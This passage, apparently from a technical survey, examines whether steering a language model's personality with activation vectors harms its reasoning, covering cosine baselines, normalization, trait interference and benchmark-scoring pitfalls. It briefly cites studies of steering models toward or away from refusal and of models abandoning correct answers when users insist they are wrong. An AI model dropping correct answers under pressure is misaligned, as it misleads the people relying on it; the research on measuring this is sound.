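Even a strong correlation between traits and abilities across a human population would not tell us what happens when someone steers a model, because steering changes one trait in one model. For example, curious people might do better on tests because they have spent decades reading, but a model steered toward curiosity for one answer has not read anything new. Some of the human correlation may also come from questionnaires that count abilities as part of openness.

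A model could still learn the correlation from its training text. If writers tend to portray curious characters as clever, the model will learn to do the same. But it would learn the association as writers portray it, which may be much stronger than the real one or have no basis at all. Gupta and colleagues tested attributes that gave no reason to expect a difference in ability, yet accuracy fell by about a third for some of them. So the size of a correlation in people is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a model.

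### Several voices in one chain of thought

More direct evidence comes from reasoning traces, the long chains of thought that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained to write before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason well partly because the trace works like a discussion among people with different personalities and expertise.

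One study compared reasoning traces on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models built on the same base models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, identified conversational behaviour in the traces. With the problem and trace length held constant, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to pose a question and then answer it. It also changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often.

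The judge then divided each trace into distinct voices and filled in a short Big Five questionnaire for each one. In one chemistry problem it found five voices, including a sceptical checker with low agreeableness and high conscientiousness. The voices in R1's traces varied more than those in V3's on four traits, especially neuroticism and agreeableness. They varied less on conscientiousness, and Kim and colleagues suggest that all the voices were more consistently hard-working. That would fit the argument from meaning, since any voice that contributes competently is likely to look conscientious.

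It is less clear that the reasoning traces contain distinct voices. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, and its estimate of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. That result may not carry over to reasoning traces, which have no real speakers to count. A judge that has to list the personalities in a text will probably find some, and a sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" could come from a disagreeable character or from a check that failed.

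The steering experiment does not depend on how the judge divides up a trace. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. The team chose one of 32,768 features in a small model derived from R1. This feature is active on words such as "Oh!", which express surprise or realisation in conversation. They added it to the model's activations at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

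Accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% at a strength of +10, and fell to 23.8% at −10. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped, by 4.17 percentage points more than random features of other kinds. This suggests that disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction would not have had the same effect, although the chosen feature raised accuracy far more than a typical conversational one. At +10 the model also compared its result with the target about six more times per puzzle. The team estimates that such strategies account for roughly a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

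This is good causal evidence that a way of talking can affect reasoning, but not that a personality trait can, because surprise is not one of the Big Five and a word like "Oh!" can simply prompt the model to recheck what it has written. Trying one combination after another also works well in Countdown, so the benefit may be smaller on problems that need a single long derivation.

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its traces still became more conversational, with more questions and more conflict between approaches. When they first fine-tuned the model on dialogues between several characters, it reached about 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28% for a copy first fine-tuned on monologues about the same problems. The Qwen model without this initial fine-tuning eventually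 caught up with the dialogue version. In a Llama model of similar size, the gap persisted, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. Dialogue seems to help a small model learn to reason, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the characters' personalities from that of the questions and objections that any dialogue contains.

### Is a verifier a personality or a step?

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) took eight stages from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 theory of mathematical problem-solving and called them personas. The personas included the Interpreter (reading the problem), the Planner (planning), the Verifier (checking) and the Arbiter (committing to an answer). The researchers then extracted a direction for each persona by the usual difference of means, using instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan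 or outline".

Next they measured the strength of each direction in every paragraph of a model's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and looked for differences between correct and wrong answers. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for instance, the Interpreter direction tended to be stronger in the opening paragraph of correct answers. Finally, they steered each model using its five most predictive combinations of persona and paragraph, adding the directions associated with correct answers and subtracting those associated with wrong ones. The last column below gives the change in accuracy as a number of questions.

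| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Change, out of 504 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% | about +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | about +11 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | about +22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | about −73 |

Herrmann and colleagues give no significance estimates. A score on 504 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the two smallest gains could easily be noise. The drop in the score of Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, is too large to be noise, but its cause is unknown. The team chose each model's layer and steering strength in earlier trials with a different set of personas, and Phi-4-reasoning got the highest strength they tried. The steering may have damaged its text in general, or it may have pushed the model into the wrong activity at the wrong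 moment.

The meaning of the directions is also in doubt. Eight random directions predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as the eight persona directions did. The persona directions also overlapped, spanning only about two to four independent dimensions, depending on the model. The Solver and Verifier directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.75, ignoring sign, so pushing a model along one would also have largely pushed it along the other.

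These personas behave more like steps in reasoning than personality traits. A trait is a lasting tendency, so we would expect a sceptical person to doubt rumours as well as proofs. But in the models' answers, the Interpreter dominates the first paragraphs and is almost absent by the end, where the Arbiter has replaced it. Herrmann and colleagues themselves describe "persona" as a functional label for a pattern of activations. If a verifier is just the activity of checking, the finding that verifiers affect accuracy shows only that one part of reasoning affects its results, which nobody disputes.

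To tell the two apart, researchers could extract a direction for scepticism from conversations about gossip or advertising that involve no problem-solving, and add it while the model works on a proof. If the model then checked its steps more often, a personality trait would have changed how it reasons. Neither Herrmann and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran this test. Kim and colleagues' sceptical checker is ambiguous in the same way, because the judge inferred the checker's personality from text in which it was checking.

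### When the right answer is a judgement

Character has its largest reported effects on tasks where the answer is partly a matter of opinion. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a leading commercial model yes-or-no questions from Netflix, such as whether a reply to a user breaks the company's guidelines on sensitive content. They had the model reason and answer as each of 1,500 personas, then scored its answers against human annotators' answers using macro-F1. This measure averages the model's scores on the "yes" and "no" cases, so that a model cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. On one task about sensitive content, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On a task about whether a recommended title suited the request, it ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65.

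Every persona answered the same questions, so these differences came from the persona. They don't show that some personas reason better than others. A correct answer here is one that matches the annotators' judgment, so a persona that shares their sense of what is offensive will be correct more often than a stricter or more relaxed one. Sharing the annotators' outlook would not help in this way on mathematics questions.

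Dong and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they look less impressive when compared with using no persona. On the task about titles, the same commercial model scored 0.51 to 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, while the personas clustered around 0.45, so most of them probably made it worse. The wider range came from one of two tasks on sensitive content, but the team does not specify which. Without a persona, the model scored 0.901 on one and 0.622 on the other, so the best persona may have improved the score a lot or clearly lowered it. The best of 1,500 personas on one set of questions would also probably do less well on a new set.

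## What orthogonal directions would and would not prove

Wang's case for a removable personality rests on the claim that personality directions are orthogonal to reasoning directions. Suppose someone measured the angle in a large model and found that this was true. Let r be a direction that some part of the model depends on for reasoning, and let v be a trait direction. Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, and the amount of the new activation that lies along r is

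r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

If the reasoning direction r and the personality direction v are orthogonal, r · v is zero, so steering along v at any strength leaves the activation's component along r unchanged. This is guaranteed only for that one reasoning direction at that one layer. Angles close to 90° are also very common in a language model, even between directions that represent nothing.

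### How small a cosine to expect by chance

Researchers usually report the angle between two directions as a cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the earlier example with two numbers, the outgoing direction was (4, 1), whose length is √17, or about 4.12. Its cosine with (0, 1), the axis a later layer used for addition, is therefore 1/4.12, or about 0.24.

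Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, whereas two random arrows on a sheet of paper can meet at any angle. The squares of the d coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and no coordinate is favored, so each square averages 1/d. The vector's cosine with a fixed direction has the same distribution as a single coordinate, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

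| Numbers in an activation | A model of this width | Standard deviation of the cosine | 95% of random pairs are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, used for the Soul Engine | 0.033 | 3.8° of a right angle |
| 4,096 | Llama-3-8B | 0.016 | 1.8° |
| 8,192 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 1.2° |

A trait direction unrelated to reasoning would have a cosine near zero with the reasoning direction, but so would a failed extraction that produced only noise. A large cosine is more informative because, at a width of 4,096, a value of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero, far too large to be due to chance.

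Random vectors get closer to orthogonal as models get wider, so a lower cosine in a larger model would not show that personality had become more separate from reasoning. A cosine of 0.03 is less than one standard deviation from zero in the smallest model in the table but nearly three in the largest.

### A better baseline for real activations

The formula assumes that a vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any two differences of means will tend to share those directions. If nearly all the variation in a 4,096-number activation were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine would be 1/√50, or 0.14, which is nine times the value in the table. An experimenter who used the table would mistake a chance cosine of 0.14 for a strong link between a trait and reasoning.

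Shuffling the labels avoids this mistake. The experimenter takes the responses that produced the extraversion direction, relabels them "outgoing" or "solitary" at random, subtracts the group means again and records the cosine with the reasoning direction. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of cosines this model's activations produce when the labels are random. The real cosine needs an explanation only if it falls outside that range.

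Even shuffled labels are a weak baseline, because two real concepts can share features that have little to do with either, such as the formality or length of the answers. Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter baseline.

### Angles depend on the inner product

Rotating the whole activation space preserves every angle, but stretching it along one axis can change the angles, and at the last layer this can be done without changing the model's output. The model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of the activation and a vector for that word. If someone halved the second number in every activation and doubled the second number in every word vector, all the scores would stay the same.

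The angles would change, though. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but halving their second coordinates gives (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the cosine of the angle between those is 0.6. Both versions of the model produce identical text, so we couldn't determine from the text which angle is the true one.

Park and colleagues, whose theorem about separable concepts came up earlier, propose choosing the inner product to suit the concepts. A general inner product has the form

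⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a square table of weights. The ordinary inner product uses the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A causal inner product is one under which every pair of causally separable concepts is orthogonal, and Park and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the inverse of the covariance of the model's word vectors can serve as M.

This estimate of M comes from the whole vocabulary, so finding that a trait direction, such as extraversion, is orthogonal to a reasoning direction would be informative, though only about the last layer. It would prove nothing if M had been chosen to make the two orthogonal. Most papers on steering use the ordinary inner product without defending the choice.

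Nor does a right angle mean that two quantities vary independently. Suppose three texts produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The two axes are orthogonal, yet anyone who knows the first number also knows the second. In general, the covariance between the amounts of an activation along u and v is

cov(u · h, v · h) = uᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. This can be far from zero when u · v is zero. A model's conscientiousness and its tendency to check results could thus rise and fall together over thousands of solutions even though their directions were orthogonal. Such a correlation wouldn't prove that the two are entangled either, since steering might change one and leave the other where it was.

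### What later layers do with the change

Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, so adding a vector can weaken a reasoning signal even when the two are orthogonal.

In a made-up example, the activation is h = (3, 4, 0) and the reasoning direction is r = (0, 1, 0). The length of h is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 its reasoning component is 4/5, or 0.8. Adding the steering vector s = (0, 0, 5), which is orthogonal to both h and r and as long as h, gives (3, 4, 5). The reasoning component is still 4 because s is orthogonal to r, but the length has grown to √50, or about 7.07. After rescaling, the reasoning component is 4/√50, or about 0.57. This is 1/√2 of its earlier value, a loss of about 29%.

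If the steering vector is k times as long as the activation, the factor is 1/√(1 + k²). *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* reports steering strength as this ratio k, and the useful range on Llama-3.1-8B stayed within ±0.5. An orthogonal vector would shrink the reasoning component by 2% at a strength of 0.2 and by 11% at 0.5. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used larger vectors in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They rescaled them to the length of the model's average activation, so k was close to 1, as in the illustration.

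The effect of this on accuracy is hard to predict. The rescaling shrinks everything else in the original activation by the same factor, so the relative sizes of those components stay the same. The model may give the same answer, or a weakened signal may be too small to affect a later step.

MLPs can also combine orthogonal directions. For example, a unit could output max(0, x + y − 1), where x is the amount of a trait and y is the strength of a reasoning signal. Raising y from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 when x is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x is 1. The effect of the reasoning signal therefore depends on the trait, even though their directions are orthogonal.

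*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter condition than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected, even when non-linear effects and effects in later layers are counted. To test this for personality, a researcher could steer a model toward extraversion while it solves problems and check whether activation along the reasoning direction changes at any later layer. The researcher would then steer along the reasoning direction and check for changes along the extraversion direction.

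### Two nearly orthogonal directions with the same effect

The clearest counterexample involves confidence, which is closer to character than most things researchers measure during reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). These models often reach an answer, write "Wait" and start checking it again. In 84 to 89% of the solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average.

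The team computed two directions, each as a difference of means. For the confidence direction, they interrupted the model after each proposed answer, had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compared high ratings with low ones. For the commitment direction, they compared the final proposal, after which the model stopped, with earlier proposals. Around the layers where the confidence direction worked best, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.028 and reached at most 0.122.

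They then added and subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the model's confidence rating and the probability that the next word would start a new round of checking. The table gives the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction.

| Model | Checking probability, commitment direction | Checking probability, confidence direction | Confidence rating, commitment direction | Confidence rating, confidence direction |
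|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.556 | 0.585 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.641 | 0.645 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.814 | 0.744 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction controlled checking about as well as the direction extracted for that purpose, even though the two were nearly orthogonal. But the commitment direction had little effect on the confidence ratings. The angle between two directions could not have predicted this difference, because cosine similarity is symmetric and influence inside a model can run mostly one way.

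The low cosine may come partly from the method. The team took the confidence direction from activations at the end of the interrupting prompt and the commitment direction from activations at the end of the proposed answer. A model may store the same information differently at these two positions, so the directions could be more closely related than the low cosine suggests.

The confidence direction also affected whole solutions. When Cheng and colleagues added a tenth of it from the first token onward, solutions became 8 to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The largest fall they highlight, from 80.8% to 75.8% for Olmo 3 on a mathematics competition, is only six fewer correct attempts out of 120, so it could be noise.

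### Whether traits are independent of one another

Nobody has measured the angles between personality and reasoning directions as thoroughly as those between personality traits. The work on traits is still relevant to this question because it tests whether orthogonal directions produce independent behaviour.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits across three model families. It finds that directions for the Big Five and the MBTI are nearly orthogonal, with an effective rank of 97 to 99%, while a less systematic collection of traits reached only 85%. Effective rank estimates how many independent dimensions a set of vectors fills. A common version is

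effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the vectors' singular values, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes, divided by their sum. Five orthogonal directions of equal length have an effective rank of 5, or 100%. Five identical ones have an effective rank of 1, or 20%.

A set of directions can score 97 to 99% on this measure even when the traits overlap a good deal. If two of five unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.5 and every other pair is orthogonal, the formula above still gives an effective rank of 4.93 out of 5, or 98.6%. If all ten pairs have a cosine of 0.3, the score is about 97%.

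Psychologists designed the Big Five to describe people with a few fairly distinct scales, so a model given descriptions of the five traits is asked for five different kinds of behaviour. Those descriptions may account for some of the distance between the trait directions, but psychologists did not design the scales to be distinct from reasoning.

If overlap between directions caused traits to interfere with one another, removing the overlap should stop the interference. The usual way to do this is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first direction and subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first:

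v₂' = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁)v₁

when v₁ has length 1. It then treats each further direction in the same way. With v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0, 0.8), which is at a right angle to v₁. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that this removed the geometric overlap and made a negligible difference to behaviour. For the Big Five that is unsurprising, as there was little overlap to remove. It is a more telling result for the trait collection at 85%.

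Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim measured the interference directly in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), using two models with 8 billion weights each. They steered toward and away from each Big Five trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses on all five traits from 1 to 5. They repeated this with several adjusted sets of directions, including one in which all five were exactly orthogonal. The table gives the difference in scores between steering toward and away from a trait for Llama-3-8B.

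| Trait steered | Shift in that trait | Largest shift in another trait | Shift in that trait, orthogonal set | Largest shift in another trait, orthogonal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
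| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering toward one trait changed some other trait about as much as the intended one. Making the directions orthogonal reduced the average magnitude of the largest side effects only from 3.1 to 2.9, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral model. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis, with openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion at one end and neuroticism at the other.

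Some of this may come from the judge, because a warm, well-organised answer can seem open, agreeable and calm to a reader who has to score all three, even if only its warmth has changed. A test based on choices, like the economic games Sun and Zhang used, would help rule this out.

These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who changed agreeableness and found that extraversion barely moved. But extraversion was already at about 85 out of 100 in that test, so it had little room to rise. Feng and colleagues also built their directions from contrasting prompts at a single layer, while Bhandari and colleagues used labelled text and combined directions from many layers. The two findings could both be correct for their own vectors, but neither supports a general rule that changing one trait leaves traits with orthogonal directions unchanged.

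Making directions orthogonal can also do harm. With orthogonal directions, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering toward openness and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it, although the higher figures come from an earlier paper. That paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), reports that strict orthogonality substantially weakened the steering, so its method adjusts only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. In the later work, the steering kept most of its strength but the text got worse. The explanation in both cases is that the overlap between directions contains something the model needs to write coherently. If a trait and reasoning overlapped in the same way, making the trait direction orthogonal to reasoning might simply make the trait direction worse.

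### Personality types as sums, and personas as subspaces

A personality type might be the sum of its parts, or it might have features that none of the parts has. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests this with the eight functions from Carl Jung's theory of types, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. The researchers scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on each function. For one function, they took the difference of means between the ten highest-scoring characters and the ten lowest. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and did the same. They then looked for the weights that best rebuilt the joint direction from the two single ones:

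u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + residual

With the joint direction scaled to length 1, a residual of 0 means that the parts explain it completely.

| Model | Correct two functions | Unrelated functions | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The last two columns show why random vectors are a poor baseline. Even unrelated functions seem to explain much of a joint direction when compared with random vectors, because all the function directions have something in common. The correct pair leaves half the residual that unrelated functions leave. A residual of 0.38 means that about 14% of the squared length is unexplained (0.38² = 0.14), so on this evidence a type is mostly, though not entirely, the sum of its functions.

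Some of that agreement probably comes from how the researchers chose the characters. A character with a very high score on one function also has a good chance of being in the top ten for the sum, so the same characters may have contributed to both directions. The study also did not test whether steering with the rebuilt direction has the same effect as steering with the original.

A persona may need more than one direction in any case. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, train a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether a prompt included a persona. They remove the direction that the classifier used, train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until the classifier can only guess. If the persona had been a single direction, the second classifier would already have failed. The removed directions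 together form the persona's subspace, and steering multiplies that part of the activation by a chosen number β:

h' = h(content) + β · h(persona)

The method separates the two parts by definition, much as the Soul Engine's training loss made its trait directions orthogonal. It counts as "content" whatever is left once the classifiers can no longer detect the persona, so the split can't show that the model itself keeps persona and reasoning apart.

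Benchmark scores are better evidence. Malik and ElSherief used one set of mathematics problems to extract a persona that answers in Chinese, then applied it to GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the subspace and by 12.8 points with a difference-of-means vector. But the difference-of-means vector also changed the persona twice as much on GSM8K as on the original problems, so the two methods were not compared at equal strength. The six personas were styles and behaviours, such as using emoji or sounding frustrated, and none was a Big Five trait.

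If traits also turn out to occupy several dimensions, showing that one trait vector is orthogonal to one reasoning vector will answer only a small part of the question. Every direction in the trait's subspace would have to be orthogonal to every direction that reasoning uses.

### Looking for the reasoning direction

So far, calling r "the reasoning direction" has assumed that a model has only one. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) defends this assumption. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of questions that require reasoning and of questions that require only recall, such as the name of a capital city, and took the difference between the two means. They report that steering a model along this direction changes how much it relies on reasoning and on recall.

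*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examines whether the direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions stays the same after further training. It does not dispute that one direction can separate them. A more basic limitation is that this direction may represent the type of question and contain little of the computation that solves it. A trait could therefore be orthogonal to it and still make the model skip a step.

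Venhoff and colleagues looked for directions for particular reasoning steps. They had three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 work through 500 tasks, then had GPT-4o label the sentences in the solutions. They extracted separate directions for expressing uncertainty, testing an example, recalling a fact and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for uncertainty, example testing or backtracking made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

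Most of the directions had low cosines with one another, which Venhoff and colleagues take as evidence of distinct mechanisms. Uncertainty and backtracking had a moderate positive cosine, but the researchers consider them distinct too because of how the model behaved under steering. In effect, they relied on behaviour rather than the cosine in both cases. The study has no steering result for deduction, the step of drawing a conclusion from what is already known. The team left it out because every language model does it, but people worried about damage to reasoning would most want to test that step.

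Some of these directions exist before a model is trained specifically to reason. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector from a base model that causes backtracking in the reasoning model built from that base. The vector does more than make words like "wait" more likely. So the same direction can have different roles before and after training, and we may not be able to infer anything about the reasoning model from an angle measured in the base model.

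The most useful direction can also change within a single problem. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found points in 200 mathematics problems where the model was unsure how to continue. They sampled 32 possible next steps at each point and had another model judge which ones made progress. This gave them many directions from unhelpful steps to helpful ones, and they sorted these directions by the model's state at the time. During a new problem, the system picks a direction that suits the model's current state.

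Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-14B solved an average of 84.4% of problems at least once in four attempts, up from 78.6%. Matching the direction to the state mattered more than any other part of the system, and removing it lowered this score by up to 5% in relative terms. That result would be odd if reasoning ability lay along one fixed direction. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *RealControlBench*, where gains from fixed reasoning directions often failed to carry over to new kinds of problem.

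A thorough test of orthogonality would therefore involve many comparisons. Five traits, four reasoning behaviours and the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B give 560 cosines. Even if all the directions were random, about 25 of the cosines would be more than two standard deviations from zero. Researchers could then support whichever result they expected, overlap or separation, by choosing which cosines to report.

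## How to tell lost ability from a changed way of answering

Giving a model the same benchmark before and after steering tests separability more directly than measuring angles does, but the scores can still be misleading. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems without steering and 68 when steered to be more extraverted. It may be reasoning worse, or it may have solved the other 12 but written the answers in a form that the marking program did not recognise. Steering may also have garbled its text, or equally strong steering in any direction might have lowered the score as much. A formatting problem, garbled text or a general effect of steering would not show that extraversion is entangled with reasoning.

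### Right answers marked wrong

A program marking GSM8K has to find one final number in several lines of working. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated models' activations to steer them toward or away from refusal, and tested them on 100 GSM8K questions at every ten degrees of a full circle. They marked the answers in two ways. The strict score accepts an answer only in a fixed format, while the flexible score takes the last number in the response. Steered models often reached the right answer in the wrong format, so their strict scores were much lower than their flexible ones. But formatting did not explain every drop, because over one arc of the circle Qwen2.5-3B did worse on every benchmark, including multiple-choice tests with no number to extract.

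The marking rule can affect a model's score more than steering does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's GSM8K responses, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Flexible scoring makes mistakes too. An outgoing model might write "The answer is 42. Want to try 3 more?", and the program would record 3. Searching the response for the correct answer is no more reliable. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked models trivia questions and then told them they were wrong. A model that replies "it's not Mars, it's Venus" has given up the right answer, but a search for "Mars" would still mark it correct. For the two models, such searches underestimated the rate of giving in by about 18 and 24 percentage points. Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as the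 judge instead, but their first run put a very small model's accuracy at 100% because their program searched the verdicts for "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT".

A talkative model can also reach the length limit before it answers. Researchers can catch most of these problems by reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

### Text that has broken down

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports accuracy and coherence separately for a method that steers with features. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy fell from 66% to 46% and coherence from 4.62 to 2.24. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% and coherence from 4.94 to 3.89. A model that can no longer write connected sentences cannot write out a derivation either, so we may learn little from these losses about the behaviour being steered.

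Discarding the incoherent responses and marking the rest can make the test easier, because the text may break down first on the hardest problems. Researchers can avoid this by lowering the steering coefficient until coherence returns to its normal level, then checking whether accuracy is still down.

Coherence is hard to measure. Vu and Nguyen used perplexity, which is high when the unsteered model gives the steered text a low probability. With one version of their method, Llama-3.2-3B gave some of its refusals in random languages, yet its perplexity stayed fairly close to normal. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a judge score fluency and relevance to the instruction separately, each from 0 to 2, and tested knowledge and mathematics with benchmarks. On Gemma-2-2B, one of the most effective steering methods lowered fluency by only 0.07 but relevance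 by 0.48, so a check on fluency alone would have missed that the answers had become less relevant.

### Would any push do the same harm?

The usual control is to steer with random vectors of the same length as the trait vector and run the benchmark again. If accuracy falls just as far, the trait did not cause the drop. If accuracy falls less with the random vectors, the result is harder to interpret, because a trait vector tends to lie along the few directions in which activations vary most, and a random vector mostly misses these. The trait vector could therefore disturb the model more than a random one without being specifically connected to reasoning.

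Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the amount of disturbance instead of the length. They run neutral prompts with and without steering and compare the probabilities, p and q, that the model gives to each possible next token:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when steering changes nothing. For a small push along v with coefficient c, it is approximately

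KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a table recording how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. If the predictions are four times as sensitive along the trait direction as along a random one, by the measure vᵀFv, the random vector needs twice the coefficient for a fair comparison.

Shuffling the labels provides a control for steering as well as a baseline for cosines. The researcher randomly swaps labels within pairs of responses, recomputes the direction, and rescales it to the original length. This control can fail when all the pairs differ in the same way. Suppose every pair differs by (4, 1). Random swaps turn some of these differences into (−4, −1), but their average still lies on the same line, so rescaling it gives back either the original direction or its reverse.

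Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen3-14B, with a direction for resisting sycophancy. A quarter of their 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four affected behaviour more than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. If a shuffled extraversion vector harmed mathematics as much as the real one, the reason might be that it was still largely an extraversion vector. Researchers who use this control should therefore report the cosines. It would also be useful to test a direction for an unrelated style, such as formality, matched on KL divergence.

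Reversing the vector is a check that takes less work. General damage should lower accuracy in both directions, so if accuracy falls in one direction and rises in the other, the effect is more specific. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that these gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the direction.

### Comparing at equal trait strength

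Methods are hard to compare at the same coefficient because they may change personality by different amounts. At a coefficient of 1, a method that lowers accuracy by four points may also make the model four times as extraverted as a method that lowers it by one. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the coefficient for 23 methods on two Gemma models and plotted side effects against the strength of the intended change. No form of activation steering produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also producing larger side effects. This result is based on an average of eleven side effects, and the order of the methods differed between individual tests, so it does not show that prompting always harms mathematical ability less.

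If steering a model toward extraversion leaves its reasoning score unchanged and steering it toward carelessness lowers the score by five points, the researcher has to check that both traits changed by a similar amount before comparing the two effects.

### Choosing the layer and strength in advance

A researcher who tries nine coefficients at each of 28 layers has 252 settings. Some will combine a strong trait with an undamaged score by luck. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and testing it on another.

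Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose the coefficient that gives the strongest control on calibration data, then keep it fixed while they test control, general ability and robustness separately. This measures what strong steering costs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead asks how much steering one can get for a given cost, and calls the answer a behaviour–capability frontier. Raj first picks the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. The coefficient is then the one that solves

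maximise G(α), subject to L(α) ≥ −ε on every benchmark

where G is the gain in the behaviour, ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and L is the lower confidence limit on the change in accuracy. Using the lower limit means that a setting qualifies only if the data rule out a loss larger than ε.

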